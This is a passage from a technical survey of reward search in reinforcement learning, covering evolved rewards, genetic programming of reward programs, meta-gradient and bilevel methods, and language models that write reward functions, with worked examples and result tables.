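Ackley and Littman evolved rewards in 1991, nearly two decades before Singh and colleagues posed the optimal reward problem. Mitchell and Forrest describe Ackley and Littman's experiment, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, in which agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two neural networks and inherits the weights of both. The *action network* chooses which neighbouring square to move to. The *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses, including its own energy,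 into a number for how good its situation is. Learning changes the action network, but the evaluation network stays the same for life.

At each step, the agent learns from the change in its own evaluation:

```
r_t  =  E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1})
```

Here x_t is what the agent senses at step t, and E is the output of the evaluation network. If E rises from 0.3 to 0.5 as the agent steps towards food, the agent receives a reinforcement of 0.2 and becomes more likely to make that move again. This signal reinforces only the latest action, so E has to reflect that food is near before the agent eats it.

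These agents' fitness is their ability to survive and reproduce in their world, with no separate ranking. An agent that has stored enough energy copies its genes, with mutations, and two neighbours can also produce offspring together. Agents die if they starve or meet a predator.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out far sooner. Inherited goals therefore improved survival only slightly over learning alone.

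The goals also seem to have been useful mainly for a time. In early generations, the genes for valuing nearby food varied little between agents, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later this pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman concluded that agents at first had to value food to learn to approach it, and that their descendants were born approaching it and no longer needed the goal. Biologists call this gradual change from a learned behaviour to an innate one the *Baldwin effect*. It fits the argument from limited agents, because the guiding reward stopped mattering once the agents no longer had to learn the behaviour.

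Ackley and Littman published no code and few of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with settings of their own and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps:

| Population | Mean survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
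| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Populations with both evolution and learning survived 61 steps longer than those with learning only, a gain of about 6%. The true difference is probably somewhat larger, because 479 of the populations with both were still alive at the cut-off, compared with 347 with learning only. Without learning, evolution did no better than random movement. Trials this short may include too few generations for evolution to have much effect.

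Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a larger improvement by replacing both of the agents' neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. These populations survived for 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning only. Rule-based agents without evolved goals therefore outlived the neural agents that had them. When an agent does badly, changing the agent may help more than improving its reward.

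Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, raised a different objection to the original experiment. Its evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these already determine which agents die and which reproduce, so evolution had little to discover. Batali and Grundy built three abstract worlds, each with sixteen states and four actions, in which the agent sees only the number of its state in binary. In one of them, each action flips one of the four bits. A state with two ones has a fitness of +1, a state with three or four has −1, and the others have 0. Every action changes the number of ones, so an agent can't stay in a good state. The best it can do is alternate between states with two ones and states with one, which earns an average of 0.5 per step.

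Evolution found evaluations accurate enough to guide learning only in some of these worlds, with some kinds of agent. The successful evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often made good behaviour more likely by exploiting regularities in the world or making its important features easier to learn. Singh and colleagues later used exhaustive search and also found that an exact copy of the fitness function is not always the best reward to learn from.

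### Evolving a reinforcer or evolving the behaviour

Evolution can shape a reward for an agent to learn from, or it can shape behaviour directly, without learning. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, compared these options in a simulated robot that has to solve several tasks. The robot first acquires general skills and later combines them to solve particular tasks. In earlier systems of this kind, the designer specified which events, such as a light coming on, should reward the robot while it practised. Schembri et al. used a genetic algorithm to find those events. They also used neural networks throughout, so the robot could deal with continuous and noisy sensor readings, whereas the earlier systems worked only in grid-like worlds.

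The robot learns by an *actor-critic* method. The actor is a network that chooses actions, and the critic is a network that predicts the return V(s) from the current situation. (This critic is not the same thing as Bratman and colleagues' critic-agent.) After each action, the robot computes

```
δ  =  r + γV(s′) − V(s)
```

If δ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its prediction for s and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. For example, if the critic predicts 0.5 before a move and 0.6 after it, with γ = 0.9 and no reward, then δ = 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, and the move is slightly reinforced even though it hasn't earned any reward yet. While the robot practises a skill, r comes from an evolved *internal reinforcer*, which is an intrinsic reward for that skill. The architecture is hierarchical, with the skills at the lower level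 and an upper level that learns how to combine them.

In *Evolution and Learning in an Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2007), the same group varied which parts of this architecture the robot learned during its life and which a genetic algorithm evolved. Systems that combined evolution and learning outperformed those that used only one. Among the combined systems, those that evolved the reinforcers had higher *evolvability* than those that evolved the skills themselves, meaning that evolution improved them more readily.

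A model by Hinton and Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, suggests why this might happen. A network has 20 connections, each either present or absent, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations works. A gene can fix a connection or leave it open for learning, and learning consists of 1,000 random guesses. An individual with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has a 1/1,024 chance of success on each guess, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the answer within its lifetime. If it couldn't learn, it would score no better than an individual with everything wrong, and selection could not favour it. Hinton and Nowlan's populations evolved fully correct genes only when individuals could learn.

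An evolved reinforcer may benefit in the same way, because even a roughly correct one can get the robot to practise something useful, whereas an evolved skill has to work without further learning. But Hinton and Nowlan designed their model to make evolution without learning nearly hopeless. Schembri and colleagues tested one architecture in one simulated setting, and their comparison is evidence that evolution can improve reinforcers more easily than skills, which doesn't imply that the finished robot performs better.

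### Robots that reproduce

Evolution can also run on physical robots, although simulations let researchers run thousands of lifetimes quickly. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, used three Cyber Rodents, two-wheeled robots 22 centimetres long, in a six-by-five-metre arena with four obstacles and many battery packs. The robots received fixed rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging from battery packs and "mating" (exchanging their evolving parameters with another robot by infrared). Evolution adjusted additional rewards for what the robots saw.

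The learning algorithm maximised the evolved rewards under constraints set by the fixed ones. These constraints were essential, because a robot that maximised only its intrinsic reward wandered about. With them, evolution found rewards for the sight of battery packs and of other robots, which led the robots to approach both. After about 130 minutes, all three robots were foraging well enough to keep going.

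This experiment needed neither an explicit model nor a simulator, which is direct evidence that reward search doesn't depend on one. But the search was small, because the researchers had already chosen what the additional rewards could depend on, and three robots can try very few candidates in an afternoon.

Other work from the same group evolved rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2007), Elfwing, Uchibe and colleagues made a robot's chance of producing offspring depend on its energy when it mated, so no central program had to compare scores. They tested this against ordinary central selection in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (2008), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya restricted the search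 to shaping rewards and evolved them alongside settings such as those that control learning updates. This restriction keeps the guarantee that comes with shaping but excludes the rewards that helped the trapped bird. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later version in which a neural network computes the potential and the evolved shaping rewards also work for agents that took no part in the search.

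Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, returned to Ackley and Littman's idea of letting birth and death do the selecting, with modern learning algorithms and hardware. Circular agents move around a simulated arena, eat food and lose energy, faster when they move with more force. Low energy and old age make death more likely, and high energy makes reproduction more likely. A child starts with a random policy and inherits only its parent's two reward weights, slightly changed:

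```
reward  =  w_food · (food eaten)  +  0.01 · w_act · (strength of movement)
```

The population started with 50 agents whose weights were near zero, and grew to between 130 and 150 agents. Ten million steps produced 300 to 400 generations and took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Kanagawa and Doya also let the weights drift without selection to see the effect of mutation alone.

In nearly all cases, the weight on food became clearly positive in all five runs, mostly above 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy by discouraging movement, and strongly positive in two. The positive weights are odd because, with a w_act of 1, an agent moving at full force receives a reward of about 1.1 per step. Four such steps give more reward than a meal does with a w_food of 4. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that rewarding movement helps newborn agents, which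 have not yet eaten and need a reason to move, but makes them waste energy once they know how to forage.

The evolved weights also depended on how much food was available. In a smaller arena, where agents ate more than four times as much per step, the weight on food stayed close to zero and the weight on movement showed no clear trend. Almost any agent survived there, so selection on these weights was weak. Evolution tunes a reward parameter only as far as it affects fitness, so some of the values in an evolved reward may come from random drift and tell a designer nothing useful.

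### Rewards written as programs

All of these searches adjust numbers in a reward whose form people have chosen. Genetic programming evolves the form as well. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used PushGP, which evolves programs in a language called Push. Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, describes Push as a language for evolving programs, with almost no syntax and with instructions that pass data to each other through stacks. Random edits therefore rarely produce a program that can't run.

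A reward program in this style might be

```
thirsty  −0.04  *  hungry  −0.01  *  +
```

where *thirsty* and *hungry* are 1 or 0. The program puts the value of *thirsty* on the stack, then −0.04, and the asterisk replaces both with their product. It does the same for *hungry* and −0.01, and the plus sign adds the two results. For a hungry, thirsty agent this gives −0.05, and for one that is only hungry it gives −0.01, the same values as in the upper row of the winning table from the exhaustive search. Mutation could change a number or replace *thirsty* with the agent's horizontal position. Recombination could insert a piece of another program.

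Niekum tested the method in Hungry-Thirsty against the fitness-based reward and the best reward from the exhaustive search. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward did better than both. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so any such program is equivalent to a table of four numbers. As Niekum says, the advantage came from finer-grained reward values. A numerical search over the same four entries could also have found them.

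The advantage of using programs became clearer when Niekum added the agent's two coordinates as inputs. A table over all four variables would need 36 × 4 = 144 entries, far too many for an exhaustive search. The four-variable search lagged behind the two-variable search until about the tenth generation, then moved ahead and ended with a slightly better reward. Food and water change corners between lifetimes, so the agent can't use its position to work out where the food is, but it can use it to work out whether it is in a corner.

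Niekum also added two, and then four, distractor variables, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Each one makes a complete table five times larger, so four make it 625 times larger, but progress slowed relatively little. Niekum inferred that evolutionary methods may generalise well to larger problems with many variables.

This inference is reasonable for the size of the search space, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to evaluate each candidate reward. A program can ignore a variable by leaving it out, and selection favours leaving out variables that are pure noise. Real tasks also contain many variables that are related to success in misleading ways, and the experiment had none. More importantly, the world stayed at 36 squares, so adding distractors enlarged the space of rewards without making each agent's lifetime take longer to run. In a harder task, an agent needs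 more experience to learn under each candidate, and genetic programming doesn't reduce that requirement.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identify three settings where searching for a reward function should help most: tasks spread over many different environments, environments that change, and short lifetimes. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, reads the improvement as statistically significant but slight when the environment stays the same, and larger when it changes or when agents have short lives. This pattern agrees with the argument from limited agents. Langdon also notes that the programs used only decimal numbers, so the search resembled ordinary genetic programming and made little use of Push's special features.

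### A thousand agents for one reward

In 2019, researchers at Google applied evolutionary reward search to robots on a much larger scale. Their system, AutoRL, tunes the weights in a reward function by training many agents, each with its own weights, and judging them all by the task's objective. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta tested it with two learning algorithms on four simulated control tasks, including one with a humanoid body. The improvement over their baselines was largest on the more complex tasks.

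Chiang, Faust and colleagues used AutoRL for a wheeled robot that navigates using noisy laser distance measurements. AutoRL first searched for the reward that led agents to complete the task most often, then kept that reward while searching for a better network architecture. The agents trained in small simulated environments without moving obstacles, but their policies also worked in new environments, with moving obstacles, and on a real robot. In new environments, they were 26% more successful than other methods at reaching a given point and 23% more successful at following a path. Both searches contributed to these gains, so the reward accounts for only part of them.

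Faust and Francis report that the search used ten generations of 100 agents. Each agent trained on five million samples, for a total of five billion, or 32 years of experience for a single robot. Only a simulator can supply that much. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, cite the resources needed to evaluate policies as one reason why methods that automate other kinds of machine learning don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. The AutoRL results show that evolved rewards can help with practical robot tasks, but the search requires about a thousand times as much training as a single agent.

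### Evolving the reward while the agent trains

Much of that computation goes into training each new agent from scratch, because it has to learn how to move before its reward can affect the finer points of its behaviour. The alternative is to keep the trained agents and change their settings as training continues.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning By Parallel Algorithm Competition*, evolved the settings of the learning algorithm during training, because Atari games take so long to learn that a thorough search with separate runs was not feasible. They ran several learners in parallel with slightly different settings, periodically selected the better ones, and continued training from those. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced at DeepMind in the same year, follows the same principle. A weak member of the population copies the network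 and settings of a stronger one, changes the settings slightly and continues training.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues extended this to rewards in 2019. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena, seeing only the screen and the game points. The objective reward came only once, for winning the match after thousands of actions, so each agent had its own weights on game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. The agent learned its policy from those weighted events, while the outer loop changed the weights according to how often the agent won.

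The population had 30 agents, and each played about 450,000 games. The trained agents beat strong human players. Agents that learned from match results alone made little progress. Agents with a fixed reward based on game points did much better, but not as well as the full system. The full system also evolved its learning settings and used a different network, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the evolved rewards alone contributed.

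Evolving rewards during training takes about as much compute as training the population once, regardless of the number of generations. Thirty agents with 450,000 games each make 13.5 million agent-games. Training 30 new agents for the full length of time in each of 50 generations would have taken 675 million. The search still takes 30 times as much compute as training a single agent, although in a competitive game the other 29 also serve as teammates and opponents.

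A reward that changes during training can also suit different stages of learning. In Kanagawa and Doya's arena, newborn agents seemed to benefit from a reward for movement that later made them wasteful. An outer loop that runs during training could raise the weight on such a reward early and lower it afterwards. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) goes further and lets each agent update its own reward function during its life. In a simplified ecosystem, its agents gave up a behaviour that their rewards had at first encouraged but that harmed them, and they adapted to new items in their surroundings.

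This saving makes the scores harder to interpret. In the optimal reward problem, a candidate reward's score is what a new agent earns when it learns from that reward. In Capture the Flag, an agent may win because of its current reward or because of a policy it copied from an agent with a different one. The final reward weights have been selected for agents that can already play well, so a beginner might learn little from them. Frequent selection also favours rewards that bring quick improvement, so a reward that helps only after long training can be eliminated before its benefits appear.

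## Learning the reward and the policy together

An evolutionary search uses only the score at the end of each agent's lifetime. But the designer also knows the agent's learning rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in behaviour. Differentiating that formula shows how a small change in the reward would have altered what the agent learned. A gradient taken through one or more learning updates is called a *meta-gradient*. PGRD differentiates through a planner and so needs an explicit model, but a meta-gradient doesn't, because the learning rule uses only experience.

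### Tracing a lifetime backwards

*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010), an early version, differentiates through an agent's entire lifetime. The agent learns by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the return of the agent's own policy instead of the best one, and it chooses actions by soft-max. Fitness therefore changes smoothly with the reward. A slightly higher reward raises some Q-values, which shifts the action probabilities and so changes the agent's expected fitness. After each lifetime, the program uses the recorded experience in place of a model of the environment. It works from the last step to the first, applying the chain rule at each step to add up every reward parameter's effect on fitness. It then adjusts the reward and runs another lifetime.

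In the Boxes world, 30 lifetimes were enough to find a good reward, while the exhaustive search went through 54,000 tables. Test agents earned a total fitness of 13,833 with the new reward, 13,374 with the winner of the exhaustive search and 11,847 with a simple hand-written reward. The new reward was 3% ahead of the exhaustive winner overall, but it worked very well for some positions of the boxes and badly for others. In Hungry-Thirsty, the gradient search needed more than 100 lifetimes, which took minutes, and its reward did almost as well as the exhaustive winner.

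The third world was a grid of three rooms with a fixed goal. After 25 lifetimes, the learned reward matched a shaping reward that Dabney and Barto had calculated from the solved task. They also tried using the solved task's values directly as rewards, but agents did worse with these than with random negative rewards. The agents were rewarded for being in a valuable square rather than for moving to a better one, so they kept looping through high-reward squares instead of going to the goal.

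Over a long lifetime, the derivatives tended to explode or vanish. The search could also get stuck at a local optimum. A lifetime without fitness gives no gradient, so Dabney and Barto changed the reward slightly at random whenever an agent in Hungry-Thirsty had failed to eat. They suggested tracing back over only the last few steps to save computation, but they didn't test this.

### Differentiating a single policy update

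Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) differentiate through just one update, which makes the method cheap enough for neural networks. Let θ again stand for the reward parameters, and let w stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy π. The guiding reward is the objective reward r plus λ times a learned intrinsic reward r_θ. The agent plays an episode and takes an ordinary policy gradient step on this sum:

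```
w′   =  w  +  α Σ_t G_t ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t)
G_t  =  Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} [ r_i + λ r_θ(s_i, a_i) ]
```

Here α is the step size and G_t is the return from step t onwards. The old parameters w count as fixed, so θ affects the new policy only through G_t:

```
∂w′/∂θ  =  α λ Σ_t [ Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_θ r_θ(s_i, a_i) ] ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t)
```

Let J(w′) be the objective return that the new policy can expect. By the chain rule, the effect of θ on J is the effect of w′ on J times the effect of θ on w′, and the program moves θ in that direction with step size β:

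```
θ  ←  θ  +  β · ∂J(w′)/∂w′ · ∂w′/∂θ
```

The factor ∂J/∂w′ is itself a policy gradient, using the objective reward alone. A direct estimate would require a second episode played with the new policy. To save experience, Zheng, Oh and Singh reuse the first episode and correct for the change in each action's probability:

```
∂J/∂w′  ≈  Σ_t G_t^obj · ∇_w′ π_w′(a_t | s_t) / π_w(a_t | s_t)
```

No transition probabilities appear. The correction doesn't account for the new policy visiting different states, so it is reasonable only while the two policies are similar.

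To illustrate one update, consider a one-step episode with two possible actions. The first action gives an objective reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The agent takes the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The intrinsic reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second. Both w and θ start at 0, so p starts at 0.5. Let α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1, and suppose the agent takes the first action.

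1. The guiding reward is 1 + 0 = 1, and the derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.5. The policy parameter moves to w′ = 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and p rises to 0.562.
2. If θ had been slightly higher, w′ would have been higher by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 times that amount.
3. At the new policy, p changes with w′ at the rate 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. Dividing by the old probability of 0.5 and multiplying by the objective reward of 1 gives 0.492.
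4. The product is 0.492 × 0.25 = 0.123, so θ rises from 0 to 0.123.

The next time the agent takes the first action, its guiding reward is 1.123, and its policy moves 12% further than it would under the objective reward. If the agent had taken the second action, neither w nor θ would have changed. In longer episodes, the learned reward can also arrive earlier than the objective reward. If an action tends to lead to success twenty steps later, the update raises the intrinsic reward for that action, and the agent receives that reward immediately.

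### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh added their method to two standard learners. For Atari games they used A2C, an actor-critic method, and trained it for 50 million steps per game, with five runs. For MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they used PPO, a policy gradient method that keeps each policy update small, and trained it for a million steps on each of five simulated bodies, with ten runs. They made the MuJoCo tasks harder by giving the objective reward only every 20 steps. One baseline learned from the objective reward alone, and the other also received a constant bonus for every step it stayed alive.

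| Test | Learned reward against objective reward alone | Learned reward against the constant bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Atari games | better on all 15, by more than 10% on 9 | better on 13, but not on Space Invaders or Asterix |
| 5 MuJoCo bodies | better on 4, worse on Ant | better on 4, about equal on HalfCheetah |

The Atari comparison favours the learned reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh tried six values of λ and four values of another weight, and reported the best result for each game. They ran the plain A2C agent only with its default settings, so it had fewer chances of a lucky result. They also chose games in which A2C left room for improvement. The MuJoCo results are more convincing because that comparison favours the constant bonus, which they tuned for each body, over the learned reward, which they did not tune.

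They also trained MuJoCo agents on the intrinsic reward alone, so the objective reward affected these agents only through θ. On three bodies, the agents did about as well as those that received both rewards. They did worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward therefore contained most of the information an agent needed to learn the task.

### What a single step misses

The one-step gradient depends only on how well the next policy does within an episode, so it penalises behaviour that lowers reward now but raises it many updates later. An agent that tries an unknown object and loses a point has learned to avoid that object for the rest of its life, but the episode's return includes only the lost point. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), in which a program learns how heavily to weight a designer's shaping reward in each situation, makes the same approximation by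 treating the earlier policy as fixed.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the original optimal reward problem, in which a reward's score is what a fresh agent earns over its whole lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. Their gradient is

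```
∇_θ J  =  E [ G_t^life · ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t) · ∂w_t/∂θ ]
```

Here G_t^life is the objective return over the rest of the lifetime, including later episodes, and ∂w_t/∂θ includes the effect of θ on all the updates so far. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues trace back through only five. They account for later rewards by training a second network to predict the objective return over the rest of the lifetime. The reward function is a recurrent network, which has a memory, and its input is the agent's history across episodes, so it can reward a first visit to a square and not a tenth. The policy learns from this intrinsic reward alone.

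They tested the method in four grid worlds:

| World | What the agent has to deal with | What agents learned to do under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | an invisible goal, in a new place each lifetime | search unvisited squares, then keep going back to the goal |
| Random ABC | object B is always bad, and the values of A and C vary between lifetimes | try A and C, then stay with the better one |
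| Key-Box | the same three values, but in boxes that need a key | fetch the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | the values of A and C swap every 250 episodes | become less committed to the current favourite shortly before a swap |

In Random ABC and Key-Box, agents using the learned reward explored nearly optimally. Key-Box has more than three billion states, and agents that learned from the objective reward never opened a box. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward also worked better than a bonus for rarely visited squares, because it stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal. When Zheng and colleagues removed the history from the reward network's input, performance dropped sharply. When they optimised the return over an episode instead of a lifetime, performance dropped in every world except Empty Rooms.

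The comparison agents started each lifetime from scratch, while the learned reward had been trained over many earlier lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues updated the reward 200,000 times, and each update used 64 parallel lifetimes with five policy updates in each. The total was 64 million policy updates, or between about 250 million and a billion steps, in grids that a person could solve in minutes. That much training is worthwhile only if many later agents use the reward.

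A fairer comparison is with methods that also carry knowledge between lifetimes but store it in a policy. MAML learns a starting policy that adapts quickly to a new task. RL² trains a recurrent policy that keeps its memory for a whole lifetime. RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents already knew how to move around the grid, whereas agents with the learned reward started with random policies. But the learned reward eventually reached about the same level as RL², and it beat MAML.

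The ranking of the methods changed when Zheng and colleagues altered the agent's actions in Random ABC, swapping left with right and up with down. RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies were tied to the old actions. The learned reward still worked, because it depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for Q-learning agents, although Zheng and colleagues had trained it only with actor-critic agents. These tests, all in a single room of 25 squares, show that the reward was useful to other agents, but not that it was the best reward for them.

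### The general problem and its exact gradient

Mathematicians call a problem of this shape *bilevel optimisation*, because the solution of one optimisation problem forms part of another. With reward parameters θ and policy parameters w, it reads

```
maximise over θ    F(θ, w*(θ))
where              w*(θ) = arg max_w  J(w, θ)
```

J is the return under the guiding reward, and F is the designer's objective. The gradient of F with respect to θ, including the change in the best policy, is the *hypergradient*:

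```
dF/dθ  =  ∂F/∂θ  +  ∂F/∂w · dw*/dθ
```

The difficult term is dw*/dθ, the rate at which the best policy moves as the reward changes. At the best policy, ∂J/∂w is zero. It must stay zero when θ changes slightly and w* moves with it, so its total derivative is zero too:

```
∂²J/∂w∂θ  +  ∂²J/∂w² · dw*/dθ  =  0
dw*/dθ    =  − [ ∂²J/∂w² ]⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂w∂θ
```

The matrix ∂²J/∂w² is the *Hessian*, which measures how sharply J curves in each direction. The formula includes it because a given change in θ moves the best policy further where J is flatter. For example, if θ and w are single numbers and J = θw − 2w², the best w is θ/4, so dw*/dθ should be 1/4. The Hessian is −4 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives −(−4)⁻¹ × 1 = 1/4.

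In the same example, the shortcuts miss part of θ's effect on w. If the agent takes gradient steps of size 0.1, raising θ by one unit moves w by 0.1 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.23 after five, approaching 0.25. The one-step gradient is too small here but has the right sign. When there are many parameters, it can also point the wrong way, because the curvature differs between directions.

The exact formula for the implicit gradient holds only where ∂J/∂w is zero, so the agent has to solve the inner loop before each change to the reward. The formula also uses the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters, and the agent would have to estimate them from noisy experience. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact formula but replaces the best policy with the result of a fixed number of policy gradient steps. *Behavior Alignment via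 Reward Function Optimization* (2023) also uses the implicit gradient, and saves computation by starting each inner loop from the previous policy and reusing old experience.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives by training two policies side by side. One maximises J. The other maximises J + cF, where c is a small number, so it leans slightly towards the designer's objective. The hypergradient is then approximately

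```
∂F/∂θ  +  (1/c) [ ∂J/∂θ at the leaning policy  −  ∂J/∂θ at the ordinary policy ]
```

In the example, let F = w. The ordinary policy settles at θ/4 and the leaning one at (θ + c)/4. Since ∂J/∂θ = w, the bracket equals c/4, and dividing by c gives 1/4 again. In reinforcement learning, ∂J/∂θ is the expected total of ∇_θ r_θ along the agent's path, which a program can estimate by running both policies and comparing the totals. Zeng and colleagues update the reward and both policies in the same loop, with faster updates for the policies, so the program never has to pause to solve the inner problem.

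Another way to avoid the Hessian is *entropy regularisation*, which gives the agent a bonus of weight τ for acting unpredictably. The best policy is then a soft-max of its own Q-values divided by τ, and Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, differentiate that formula directly. The gradient of a Q-value is the expected total of ∇_θ r_θ from then on, so the agent can learn it just as it learns Q-values, with ∇_θ r_θ in place of the reward. The resulting gradient has the same form as the one in PGRD, but uses learned estimates instead of a planner.

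### What the 2026 analyses prove

These papers study how much experience a method needs before the squared length of the hypergradient falls to ε. The most recent result is in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026). The counts in the table omit constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Samples needed | States and actions | Main assumptions about the inner problem |
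|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | ε⁻³ | finite | invertible Hessian; a condition that rules out false optima |
| Zeng and colleagues, bonus shrinking to zero | ε⁻¹⁰ | finite | the same |
| Saxena and colleagues | ε⁻², plus errors that more data does not remove | continuous | no false optima; a policy network that can nearly represent the soft-max policy |
| Gaur and colleagues | ε⁻² | continuous states, finite actions | a strong pull towards a reference policy; features that can represent the true values |

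Reducing ε tenfold takes 100 times as much experience at a rate of ε⁻², a thousand times as much at ε⁻³ and ten billion times as much at ε⁻¹⁰. The ε⁻¹⁰ rate applies to solving the original problem without an entropy bonus. A fixed bonus requires far less experience, but Zeng and colleagues found in their experiments that it generally leads to a worse solution of the original problem. All these guarantees are for reaching points where the hypergradient is nearly zero, which may be only local optima, as with PGRD.

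The condition that rules out false optima is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*:

```
½ ‖∇J(w)‖²  ≥  μ ( J_max − J(w) ),     μ > 0
```

The gradient must be clearly different from zero wherever the policy is worse than the best one, so that gradient ascent can't get stuck. Gaur and colleagues construct an example in which a smooth policy violates this condition even though the agent can represent its values exactly. They therefore derive the curvature they need from conditions at the start of training, and prove that learning stays in the region where that curvature holds. As a result, their theorem covers only policies near the reference policy.

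The bilevel problem also assumes the agent finds the best policy for every reward, which removes much of the original reason for reward search: the agent's limits. If F is the objective return and the policy class can represent the best behaviour, the designer could use the objective reward and skip the outer loop. The bilevel form is more useful when F can't serve directly as the agent's reward. The main example in these papers is preference learning, where F measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

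The experiments are small compared with the scope of the theorems. Zeng and colleagues' method found better solutions than comparable methods when placing a goal in a 10 × 10 grid and when training a small language model to write cheerful tweets. Gaur and colleagues confirmed their predicted rate on a toy problem with an exact solution. They also got higher returns than an adapted earlier method on a simulated walker, across five runs. The main text of Saxena and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical.

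Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-learning methods on simulated robot tasks, using preferences that a program generated from the true reward. Their convergence theorem assumes exact access to the gradients and Hessians, which was not available in the robot experiments. The Atari and MuJoCo results of Zheng, Oh and Singh come with no guarantee of convergence. No theorem covers what the agents in these larger tasks actually do, so a designer choosing a method for such tasks today has to rely on experiments.

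Some designs avoid differentiating through the learning process. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which a separate reward agent observes the policy agent and learns, also by reinforcement learning, to supply rewards that raise the objective return. This design is similar to the critic-agent of Bratman and colleagues.

### Whether reward design has a differentiable objective

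In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) use a language model to evolve reward programs and have people judge the resulting behaviour. They reject gradient methods for reward design, citing "the lack of a differentiable cost function", because fitness comes from human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula.

That reason isn't sufficient, because a policy gradient never differentiates the fitness. If F(h) is the score of an episode h, then

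```
∇_w E[ F(h) ]  =  E [ F(h) Σ_t ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t) ]
```

The program needs the score as a number and the derivative of the agent's action probabilities, which it can compute. In the worked update above, the objective reward was 1 for one action and 0 for the other, so it was not differentiable, but its expected value, p, changes smoothly with w. A person could supply the same 1 or 0 by watching an episode and marking it pass or fail. Atari scores also jump from one value to the next, and the program has no formula for them.

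The objection holds for two other reasons. Hazra and colleagues search over Python programs. A gradient could tune the numbers inside each program, but it could not add a missing term, such as one for smooth steering. Their evaluators also tick boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour are satisfactory and which need improvement. A language model can use that feedback when it rewrites a reward, but the gradient above uses only the score.

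The number of judgements also matters, because sampled gradients are noisy and need many scored episodes. Hazra and colleagues show people clips of 30 to 40 seconds, so one person would need at least 83 hours to score 10,000 clips. By comparison, the Atari agents trained for 50 million steps per game. When there are too few human scores, a designer can use preference learning to fit a model to people's judgements and use its predictions as the score, but the model's mistakes then also affect the search.

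## Language models that write and revise reward functions

Genetic programming can add new terms to a reward function, but it edits programs at random. A language model can use information from its training on text and code to write a reward function for a task such as pressing a button, in the form of a short Python program. Since 2023, many researchers have used language models this way in the outer loop.

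### One round of the search

```
give the model the task description and the environment's source code
for each round
    the model writes K candidate rewards as Python functions
    discard or repair candidates that do not run
    for each remaining candidate
        train a policy under it
        score = objective reward of the trained policy
    keep the best candidate
    give the model its code, its score and its training statistics
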